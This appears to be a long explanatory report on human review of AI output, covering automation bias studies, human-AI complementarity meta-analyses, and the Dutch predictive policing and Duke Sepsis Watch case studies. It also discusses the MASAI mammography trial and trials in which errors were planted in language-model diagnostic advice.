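Automation bias lowers h because the reviewer lets through errors they might have caught alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 77 per cent of participants given one form of assistance adopted the AI's suggestion when it was right, and 61 per cent adopted it when it was wrong. These figures come from low-confidence questions, where human judgement is most needed.

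The bias can also affect how people judge evidence without measurably changing their accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people word puzzles and asked whether a theme was present. Some had no AI help, some saw a recommendation from a system that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying that a theme was present, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. Those who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much evidence as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw a recommendation without an explanation.

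In a forensic task, a lower threshold of this kind would mean more false matches. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling themes from impostors, but their thresholds were no more stable. The participants were members of the public, so the result is only weak evidence about trained examiners. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathology experts gave the AI's advice about as much weight as their own first assessment, and relied on it more under time pressure.

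Habit may make reviewers less likely to catch errors. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Nicolas Spatola (2026), who studies how people use automated advice, summarises his experiments. He writes that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors when the guidance went wrong.

One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *First Impressions* (2026) offers some support from online shopping, where AI summaries of customer reviews swayed people most when they came before the reviews and often changed nothing when they came afterwards. Yin, Ngiam and colleagues found that the timing of AI advice also affected the accuracy of physicians' diagnoses.

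But people who judge first may cling to their first answer. In the knee MRI study, the radiologists gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 21 times and kept their own 202 times. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 46 times and kept their own answer 238 times. Campagner and colleagues' counts show that in all four studies where clinicians and AI together failed to beat the AI alone, clinicians rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice. These counts suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" the paper warns of, in which a strong AI system weakens people's efforts to correct it.

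A small experiment found the same reluctance outside medicine. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles and then saw an AI's answers. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, although they had been told the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent.

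Asking for a first judgement therefore tends to raise both h and f, so it suits a system that is often wrong better than one that seldom is. A possible remedy is to have someone else settle disagreements between the reviewer and the system. *Judge first, then ask*, an online learning module, describes a 2026 analysis of ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The person and the model answered independently, and only their disagreements needed further work. According to the module, this beat the usual arrangement, in which the person accepts or rejects a recommendation, on all ten datasets. However, the module's account is second-hand, and a third opinion adds both cost and information.

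### Whether people do better with AI than either does alone

The largest body of evidence on combining people and AI comes from older systems. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as a case reviewer does.

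Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). So a hospital could truthfully report that AI had improved its doctors' accuracy, even if the AI would have done better without them.

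People and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with tasks from a single study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone scored 73 per cent, people alone 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

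The type of task also mattered. Choosing among fixed options produced losses (g = −0.27), while creating something open-ended, such as a text or an image, produced a gain that was not statistically significant (g = 0.19). Results varied widely between experiments, many of which used crowdworkers or students, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2023, so more tasks have probably moved into the group where adding a person worsened performance.

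A later re-analysis of the same 74 papers, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), gives more reason for hope. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases, so participants had little chance to discover where the AI was weak. When people received explanations without this feedback, the human–AI combination did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. No study had varied feedback experimentally, so something else about these studies may account for the difference. Reviewers at work may also get little feedback, since a university, for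 example, seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

### Whether explanations help

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Newer systems can write fluent explanations in ordinary language, and researchers have tested whether these work better.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned above a certain income. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Explanations made them follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, so h and f in the formula both fell, and accuracy did not change. Participants learned after every answer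 whether they had been right, so explanations and feedback together do not guarantee improvement, at least over 26 cases.

Cohen and colleagues found that the task made a large difference. In the first of two further experiments, 100 people in five groups attempted visual puzzles, 60 per cent of which the AI answered correctly. One group worked alone and scored 24.6 per cent. The other four received AI help as a bare answer, a written explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities. They scored between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant difference between the four kinds of help. When the AI was wrong, participants given written explanations found the right answer only 16.2 per cent of the time.

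The last experiment gave 80 participants verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was again right 60 per cent of the time. Written explanations from ChatGPT-5 raised participants' accuracy to 72.5 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for explanations by human experts and 48.5 per cent for the AI's answer alone. People who saw the ChatGPT-5 explanations corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's errors, compared with 27.5 per cent for those who saw only the answer. They also agreed more often with the AI's correct answers, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each group had only 20 people, so the result needs repeating.

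A plausible reason for the contrast is that a reader can check a verbal argument line by line but has to compare a written account of a visual pattern with the picture. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis consistent with this, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to make the effort. Showing the AI's intermediate steps can also make its work checkable. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that this helped on hard tasks where the AI's advice was misleading, but people who made mistakes while checking the steps then relied on the system too little.

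An explanation is useful to case reviewers when it points to something they can check. A radiologist who reads "The spot is denser than the surrounding tissue" can look at the image again, whereas a fluent paragraph about the likely causes of bleeding might make her more confident without giving her anything to check.

### Whether to drop review where AI does better alone

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out a basic objection to all this effort. Developers build many AI systems to make better decisions than human experts, and if they succeed, the reviewer is less accurate than the system. The losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found in such cases, and the rise from 100 to 436 errors in the example, suggest that the institution should then let the system decide. Keeping the reviewer would cost money and harm people whose correct results the reviewer overrides.

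A reviewer who is usually less accurate than the system can still help, though, by overriding it only when they have relevant information it lacks. Psychologists call these "broken leg" cases, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a trip to the cinema for someone who has just broken a leg. The danger is that reviewers treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind. Dropping review makes sense where tests show that they do, and that stricter instructions don't stop them.

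Defenders of review also argue that it guards against rare failures. A tool that gets 1 per cent of images wrong on average may get 30 per cent of one scanner's images wrong in the week after a software update. Over 10,000 of those images, the reviewer from the worked example would cut the errors from 3,000 to 1,480. But this assumes that the reviewer stays attentive through months of good outputs, and Spatola's findings suggest that attention may fade. The reviewer would also add errors in normal weeks.

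*A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that, if probabilities are calibrated and all errors count equally, a reviewer who can check only a fixed number of cases does the most good by checking those with predicted probabilities nearest 50 per cent. Cohen and colleagues used existing answers to their visual puzzles to calculate how a similar policy would have performed. The policy accepts the AI's answer when it is clearly ahead of the next option and otherwise uses the person's. It would have scored 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for the best group of participants, but it still needs a trial. Selective review also lets through mistakes the AI makes with high confidence, which a faulty update could produce.

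The argument from unequal harm is sound when the reviewer's mistakes are the less serious kind. An institution can arrange this by allowing overrides in only one direction. For example, a university might let a reviewer clear a student whom the software has flagged for cheating, but not accuse a student it hasn't flagged. Wrongful overrides would then clear some students who cheated, but would not add any false accusations.

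Legitimacy is a separate reason to keep a person involved, since dignity or the need to explain decisions may justify it even if decisions become somewhat less accurate. The data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions lists fairness, accountability and harm prevention among the benefits that effective oversight should bring (EDPS, 2025). If the aim is to give affected people a hearing, a reviewer who hears objections and can change the result may do so better than one who glances at every output, and would introduce fewer errors.

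The case for dropping review also assumes agreement on what a correct output is. No later test can show who deserved a job interview, in the way that a later scan or an operation can show whether a spot was a bleed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) asks whether a reviewer at a company using a hiring system would be bound by the provider's definition of fairness, such as a minimum selection rate for minority groups, and notes that the accepted standard may change over time. Without an agreed standard, nobody can measure e, h or f, so an institution can't show that the AI does better alone or that its reviewers improve on it.

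## Translating AI output for the people who act on it

People who act on an AI system's output may rely on a translator's account of it. A police manager may decide where to send patrols without ever opening the crime map, and an emergency doctor may learn that a model has flagged a patient only when a nurse phones.

Translators work out what the outputs mean and select which ones to pass on. They add facts that the system did not use, adapt the result to the listener, and persuade the listener to take it seriously. Every step requires judgement, but selection probably matters most for accuracy. Leaving out a prediction has the same effect as overriding it, and often nobody records the omission.

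In organisation research, *knowledge brokers* are people who carry knowledge between groups they do not belong to. Waardenburg (2021) explains in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence* that brokers are usually thought to need a good knowledge of both groups' work. However, people who translate AI output, or *algorithmic brokers*, may be unable to find out how the system reached a particular result.

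Researchers have followed such brokers closely at the Dutch police and at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina. Both sets of studies are several years old, and the systems gave scores or maps with no explanation in words.

### The Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police wanted to send patrols to places where crimes were about to happen, so their own data scientists, inspired by the American program PredPol, built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS). It divides the country into 125-by-125-metre squares and the day into four-hour blocks, and predicts a week ahead where and when crimes such as burglary are most likely.

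Waardenburg counts 47 predictive variables, while Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2018) count 50 in *Hotspots and blind spots*. Of the 47, 19 describe the people and homes in a square (for example, the average house price) and 28 describe its crime record (for example, the time since the last burglary). The data scientists left out information about individuals to prevent profiling.

CAS combines the variables by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes/no outcomes:

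log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇

Here p is the probability of a given type of crime in a square, and x₁ to x₄₇ are the values of the variables. The b's are weights that the model learns from three years of crime records. Squares above a set probability appear in colour on a map, and a darker colour means a higher probability.

CAS started in one police district in 2013. The police tested it in five large cities in 2015, and by 2018 nearly all 168 Dutch stations were using it. Waardenburg studied its use in one large city for 31 months, from October 2016 to April 2019. She spent 565 hours observing intelligence work and doing some of it herself, held 33 formal interviews and collected 431 documents. The department she followed had only about 15 full-time staff, but she also attended regional and national meetings where officers from other stations described their struggles with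 the predictions. Her research is good evidence of how the work changed, but she did not set out to measure whether CAS reduced crime.

### From information officer to intelligence officer

The lead developer, whom Waardenburg calls Dennis, doubted that police officers would be willing to interpret the output themselves. The police gave the task to "information officers", back-office staff who looked up crime numbers and suspects' records for colleagues. The job had low status, and one information officer described it as a shelter for police officers with back problems or illnesses. In 2013 the police renamed them "intelligence officers" and rewrote the job description to include interpreting data as well as collecting it.

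After the 2015 test, evaluators from the police academy proposed that the officers update predictions after local changes, such as a burglar's arrest, add information, such as the usual method of the crime, and explain why CAS had predicted it. The data scientists agreed and assumed that the officers needed only the maps and the police databases to do this. But the maps showed only probabilities, so the officers had to explain why a square was red without knowing what the model had based its prediction on.

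*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) describes three roles that the officers took on in turn: messenger, interpreter and curator. A messenger *extracts* predictions from the system and *transfers* them to the users. An interpreter *examines* the predictions against other data and *domesticates* them, putting them in terms that make sense in police work. A curator *substitutes* something else for the predictions.

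As messengers, the officers passed on all the predictions to police managers, who did not look at the map themselves. Each week an officer clicked through 42 time blocks for each of four types of crime and typed the results into a document. The document listed about 28 time blocks and 56 locations, because the officers were afraid to leave out a prediction that might come true. The managers found the list too long and wanted to know the likely causes.

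As interpreters, the officers tried to learn how CAS worked. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show the reasons for each prediction, and one officer said that even the top three variables would help. The data scientists gave them the full list of variables but said it was hard to show why the model had predicted a particular crime.

That answer is doubtful for a logistic regression. The formula adds up each variable's weight times its value, so the data scientists could probably have listed the largest contributions for any square. The list would not have revealed causes, and it can mislead when several variables rise and fall together. It might still have helped one officer, who said he would suggest patrols if past crimes had driven the prediction, but would suggest warning residents to improve their locks if signs of wealth had driven it. An institution with a legal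 duty to ensure that staff can interpret outputs correctly would have good reason to ask for such a list.

The 2022 paper calls the boundary between the officers and the model "impassable", though Waardenburg acknowledges that CAS was a fairly simple learning algorithm. Part of the barrier was organisational, as the data scientists worked in another building and met the intelligence officers about twice a year.

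The officers then looked for reasons in the police databases. They noticed that CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. When residents had been out all day, a burglary report might give the time as 08:00 to 18:00, and the officers concluded that CAS counted only the start of that period. They suggested another method, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer reported predictions of car burglary in areas closed to cars, Dennis answered that there was a parking area there. A system monitor should investigate possible faults like these, but the officers had no authority to make anyone do so.

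### Choosing hotspots and adding suspects

The officers were more successful at learning what the police wanted. They showed police officers printed predictions and asked what could explain them. Managers told the officers to provide as little as possible, so the officers cut the weekly list to five time blocks and two locations.

They chose partly by their own rules, such as deleting burglary predictions if there had been no burglaries the week before. CAS already factored in the number of burglaries in the previous two weeks, so this rule counted recent crime twice. The rule also removed predictions for quiet places, where patrols had the least reason to go unprompted.

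In November 2017, Waardenburg and colleagues watched an intelligence officer, Louisa, choose among four burglary hotspots, two of them familiar trouble spots and two that had never appeared before. She and a colleague picked the new ones because they thought patrols would get bored with the same places and would take the predictions more seriously if they varied. Their reasoning was practical, since a hotspot is of no use if patrols ignore it. But someone reading the briefing slide would assume that the chosen hotspots had the highest risk.

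Managers also asked for names. One of them, Rudy, said that officers would scan an area more carefully if the slide included possible suspects. The data scientists had kept individuals out of the model to prevent profiling, but the intelligence officers searched the databases for people who had been active nearby and put them on the same slide as the prediction. This made the suspects look like part of the algorithm's output.

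At a briefing in June 2018, the slide showed a predicted rise in nuisance and a suspect whom Louisa had added. Several police officers objected that he was a much "tougher guy" and that it was ridiculous to watch him for mere nuisance. Their commander ended the discussion by saying that the information came from the intelligence department, so there would surely be a reasonable link. The officers gave way, although they knew something relevant about the man and the link was Louisa's guess.

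### How the officers came to replace the predictions

By the last stage, as curators, the officers trusted their own searches more than CAS. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted past crime reports and estimated when each crime happened, using the whole period given in the report. The tool showed past patterns but made no predictions. The officers first used it to identify a problem, then checked whether the CAS output matched. They gave managers a single slide with a short recommendation and no source.

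The managers did not know about the change. They had shown little interest in methods, and some checked their phones during explanations, so the head of the intelligence department told his staff not to bother them with the choice of tools. The managers usually followed the intelligence officers' advice. They gave the officers about 20 minutes at the start of management meetings and relied mainly on them for patrols' weekly task lists, which neighbourhood officers had previously written. Some police officers came to regard their local colleagues' judgement as subjective and the intelligence officers' recommendations as based on data.

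During the study, burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 per cent in a year, and the station won a national award for the largest reduction. Managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm. Waardenburg notes that the fall may have had other causes, such as criminals moving to cybercrime. Even if the patrols helped, the fall is not evidence that CAS was accurate, because the intelligence officers had discarded most of its predictions before any patrol went out.

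### Sepsis Watch at Duke University Hospital

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill within hours or days. No single test confirms it, and experts who review the same records often disagree. Treatment is more standardised, and staff should complete a "bundle" of tests and drugs soon after they recognise the condition.

Staff at Duke had grown tired of alerts from an earlier warning system. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that pop-ups appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients and that staff cancelled 86 per cent of notifications. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) reports that nurses dismissed 63.4 per cent. The designers of the new system, Sepsis Watch, therefore placed a nurse between the model and the emergency doctor.

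The model is a neural network that uses vital signs, test results, medication and medical history. Every hour it estimates each patient's chance of meeting the hospital's criteria for sepsis within four hours. Patients who score above 60 per cent appear on a tablet as red cards, and those who already meet the criteria appear as black cards. At the 60 per cent threshold, the model's positive predictive value was 20 per cent, so about four in five high-risk alerts were false alarms.

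Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team watch the cards from outside the emergency department. When a patient's card is red or black, a nurse reviews the patient's record and phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list and tracks the bundle until staff complete it. If not, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. The nurse may not diagnose sepsis or start treatment, and can move a card to either list only after speaking to the doctor.

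For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency doctors in early 2019, starting four months after the launch. All of them worked at the hospital that built the system and had volunteered to be interviewed, and four had helped design it, so their views may be more favourable than their colleagues'.

Before phoning a doctor, nurses read the patient's reason for coming in, history, test results and medication, and above all the notes that emergency staff were writing. One nurse said she usually began by giving her name, explaining that she was from Sepsis Watch and telling the doctor that the patient had come up as high risk. She then mentioned something from the record, such as a cough or a blood test the doctor had already ordered, and asked whether the doctor was thinking of sepsis. This showed that she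 had read the record, while leaving the diagnosis to the doctor.

### When doctors asked for a reason

Some doctors wanted to know why the sepsis model had flagged a patient, but Sendak and colleagues had made no deliberate effort to explain its scores. They argued that the standard treatment is the same whatever the cause of the sepsis, and that doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. To build trust, they tested the model on the hospital's own data and presented its successes and failures at staff meetings. They also warned in a one-page fact sheet that high scores came with no explanation.

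That is a reasonable defence of using the model, but it did not help a nurse on the phone. One of the nurses, Dina Sarro, says in the press article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she would have no good answer because the warning was "based on an algorithm".

The nurses could not say why the score was high, but they could point to findings in the patient's record that made sepsis worth considering. If a doctor objected that the patient's vital signs were stable, a nurse could explain that the aim was to catch sepsis before they became unstable. The findings a nurse mentions give the doctor something to check, but they may not be the ones that raised the score, so they do not explain the model's output.

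Doctors had other objections. One complained that every call interrupted the department's work and often gave her no new information. Another said that whenever he ordered blood cultures, which test for infection, he got a Sepsis Watch call an hour later. If he was right, the alert partly reflected his own suspicion and was poor evidence that he had missed something. Doctors also described patients who reached intensive care without any alert, and false alarms for people with lung disease. One nurse said that, early on, some doctors feared a malpractice suit if they declined treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

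The nurses were uncomfortable assessing patients from a nearly empty record and often waited for more information before they called. Waiting made the call easier to justify but used up some of the early warning the model was meant to provide. One nurse said it was hard to press doctors who did not know her, and that working in the same department might have made it easier.

### What Elish and Watkins mean by repair work

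Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke in *Repairing Innovation*, a 2020 report for the research institute Data & Society. They argue that a new system can break existing working relationships even when it functions as designed. A nurse in another part of the hospital now had to phone a senior doctor about the doctor's own patient, which disrupted the flow of information and the usual hierarchy. *Repair work* means fixing such disruptions so that people can use the technology.

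Nurses did most of this work. In a later talk hosted by Data & Society, Elish discussed this work with Sarro and a Duke programme manager. Nurses used what they knew of the emergency team's schedules, judged the doctors' mood by asking how they were, and drew on their own clinical experience. Elish and Watkins say that institutions tend to overlook such work because they associate innovation with building the model. A hospital that copied Sepsis Watch without paying for the nurses' time would leave out part of the system.

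The research is clear evidence that the nurses did this work, but weaker evidence that Sepsis Watch would have failed without them, because the hospital did not run the same model with alerts sent straight to doctors. The failure of the older pop-ups suggests it would have, but that system was also less precise. Elish had separate funding, though she wrote the 2019 paper with the system's developers.

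There is less evidence about how patients fared. Sendak and colleagues registered a clinical trial in advance, set targets for improvement and discussed turning the system off if it missed them. They report in their fact sheet that the workflow improved completion of the treatment bundle, but this measures what staff did and doesn't show whether more patients survived. Elish reports that the team aimed to manage sepsis better and did not promise fewer deaths. Duke was still using the system when the Data & Society report was new, according to the press article from that time. An undated Duke Health page for referring doctors also describes it as in use, with 86 variables and the same consultation between the rapid response team and the doctor.

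### What each translator could check

A Duke nurse could compare an alert with the patient's record, and the doctor she phoned could examine the patient within minutes. Later tests would often help show whether the alert was right, although experts disagree about some cases of sepsis. A translator at the bedside can check more. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, who was listening to the ambulance crew's report on a patient when a sepsis flag appeared.

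An intelligence officer could look up past crimes but had no equivalent of the examination. If a patrol visited a hotspot and no burglary took place, the prediction might have been wrong or the patrol might have deterred the burglar, so the officers had little chance to learn whether, or in which neighbourhoods, CAS was better than their own judgement. They also started with less relevant knowledge than the nurses, who had clinical training, as the doctors did. The old information officer's job had required no knowledge of police work or technology.

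Yet the translators who were less able to check the AI's output gained more power. The police managers did not want to see the predictions or hear how the officers had reached their advice, so nobody could contradict the officers. The nurses' influence was limited because a doctor had to agree before treatment began, and the doctors had the same records and strong views of their own. Some doctors wanted more information from the program, including which sepsis cases they had missed and the model had caught.

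### When translation hides a human judgement

Intelligence officers can be right to replace a prediction. They could take account of a recent arrest, and they had good reason to doubt CAS's timing. But nobody compared their choices with the predictions they had dropped. When they cut 56 locations to two, they overrode dozens of predictions without recording it, and some of those overrides may have been wrong. The police could have checked by keeping both lists and counting the crimes that followed at the locations on each, though patrols would have affected the counts in the places they visited.

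The secrecy also did harm by discouraging police from questioning recommendations. A manager who knew that a recommendation came from an officer's reading of old reports could have asked which reports, or asked a neighbourhood officer for their view. Because police officers believed it came from a complex algorithm, they set aside their own knowledge, as they did at the nuisance briefing. They would have found it easier to object if the suspect had been labelled as an intelligence officer's suggestion.

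Waardenburg recommends clear limits on brokers' work and close monitoring to stop translation from turning into substitution. Monitoring would have been difficult at the Dutch station as long as the managers preferred not to know where the advice came from. Waardenburg also wants developers and users to learn more about each other's work, which might have led the data scientists to take the complaint about burglary times more seriously.

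At Duke, the doctor could more easily tell the nurse's contribution from the model's. The nurse said she was calling from Sepsis Watch, gave the risk category and added facts that the doctor could find in the record. But the doctor still could not see some of her judgement, such as how long she had waited before phoning or which other patients she was still waiting to call about.

A language model could now write the reasons that both groups lacked, for every red card or red square. Marusich and colleagues' results suggest that such text could make a nurse's call more persuasive without making the alert more reliable, though the doctor could look up any test result it mentioned. A plausible cause for a burglary that has not yet happened would be much harder to check, and an intelligence officer who pasted it onto a slide would be adding another guess that looked like a finding.

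## Review of AI output in hospitals and health insurance

A doctor who reviews an AI system's suggestion about a patient can usually look at the scan again, ask another question or order a test. Health insurers also have doctors review refusals, but these doctors work through a queue of files on people they will never meet, often after software has already recommended an answer. Researchers have tested clinical review in randomised trials, while most of what outsiders know about insurance review comes from journalists and lawsuits.

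### One radiologist or two

Sweden's breast screening programme normally uses double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that need only one radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading, and later excluded 19. This left 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

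The AI system, Transpara 1.7, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains that one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The system also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas on the images.

The table combines the final results with detection and workload figures from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review that covers all three published analyses of the trial. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

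| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | (baseline) |

If workload means the number of readings, a programme that gave about 88 per cent of examinations one reader instead of two would cut its workload by 44 per cent.

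The main worry was that interval cancers would rise. The researchers had set in advance an acceptable limit of 20 per cent above the rate under double reading. The observed rate was 12 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. AI-supported reading therefore met the limit, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers.

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening caught:

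cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

For the AI group, sensitivity was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80.5 per cent. The increase comes almost entirely from the extra cancers found at screening. There were 1.4 more of these per 1,000 women but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some may have been dangerous cancers caught early. Others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. Sánchez points out that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

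The MASAI trial is strong evidence that a screening programme can have one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms without missing more cancers, but much weaker evidence about what that radiologist contributes. The trial had no group in which the AI decided alone and none in which a single radiologist worked without it, so the results don't show how many of the AI's errors the radiologists corrected.

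The system makes errors. In a Norwegian screening cohort, *Performance across different versions* found that version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers found by screening but only 45.0 per cent of interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, a single radiologist would have read the mammograms of the cancers that did not get the top score. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found by screening but did no better on interval cancers.

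### When the software leaves a cancer unmarked

A single radiologist is a good safeguard only if she searches an image the AI has not marked as carefully as she would without AI. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, whose median experience was 14 years. The readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while equipment tracked their eye movements. For cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it.

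AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers had fewer fixations and shorter gazes when the AI had missed a cancer. Readers spent 25 seconds on cases without prompts, compared with 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

The study was small, and its designers deliberately included many AI errors. MASAI tested the same arrangement with real patients and did not find a rise in interval cancers. Either the effect is weaker in everyday screening, or the AI helped radiologists find more cancers than it led them to overlook. If the second explanation is right, a screening programme could gain more by having radiologists read low-scoring images without seeing the AI's marks.

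Wrong suggestions can do as much damage as missing ones. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong, far more than a hospital would accept from a real product.

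### Diagnosis with a language model

A doctor who consults a language model describes the patient's history, examination and test results, and receives a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. The doctor compares the list with their own and decides what to test for or treat. Sánchez suggests that such a list is harder to review than a mark on a mammogram. A radiologist can check a marked area by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. He presents this as a hypothesis, and it fits the earlier finding that explanations help reviewers most when they point to something the reviewer can check.

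In 2024, Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, a later study by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested ways for 70 clinicians to work with AI as a collaborator. According to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), diagnoses improved whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but the clinicians and AI together did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

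In the dermatology study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites them in its answers. For the test with doctors, CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 exam-style questions, then saw CORA's answer to each with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

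The published counts imply that CORA alone answered about 87.5 per cent of the questions correctly, more than the physicians did in their final answers. The physicians corrected 34 per cent of CORA's errors (h, in the terms used earlier) but wrongly overrode 10 per cent of its correct answers (f), so the number of errors rose from 92 to 128 over 736 decisions. This was not a randomised trial, and the physicians were answering multiple-choice questions, so they couldn't examine patients. In practice, an examination might tell a dermatologist something that the system does not know.

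The citations strongly affected whether physicians accepted CORA's answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a source supported it, compared with 34 per cent if they didn't. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. These last numbers are small, but they suggest that a hospital should not treat a cited source as a safeguard on its own. CORA's sources were still a useful cue on average, because its answers were right more often when the sources supported them.

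### Trials that planted errors in the advice

Some researchers have measured how far bad AI advice misleads doctors by deliberately adding errors to the advice. Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran such a trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations shown to half the physicians.

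Physicians who received the faulty set scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the others. The advice was optional, but about 70 per cent used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

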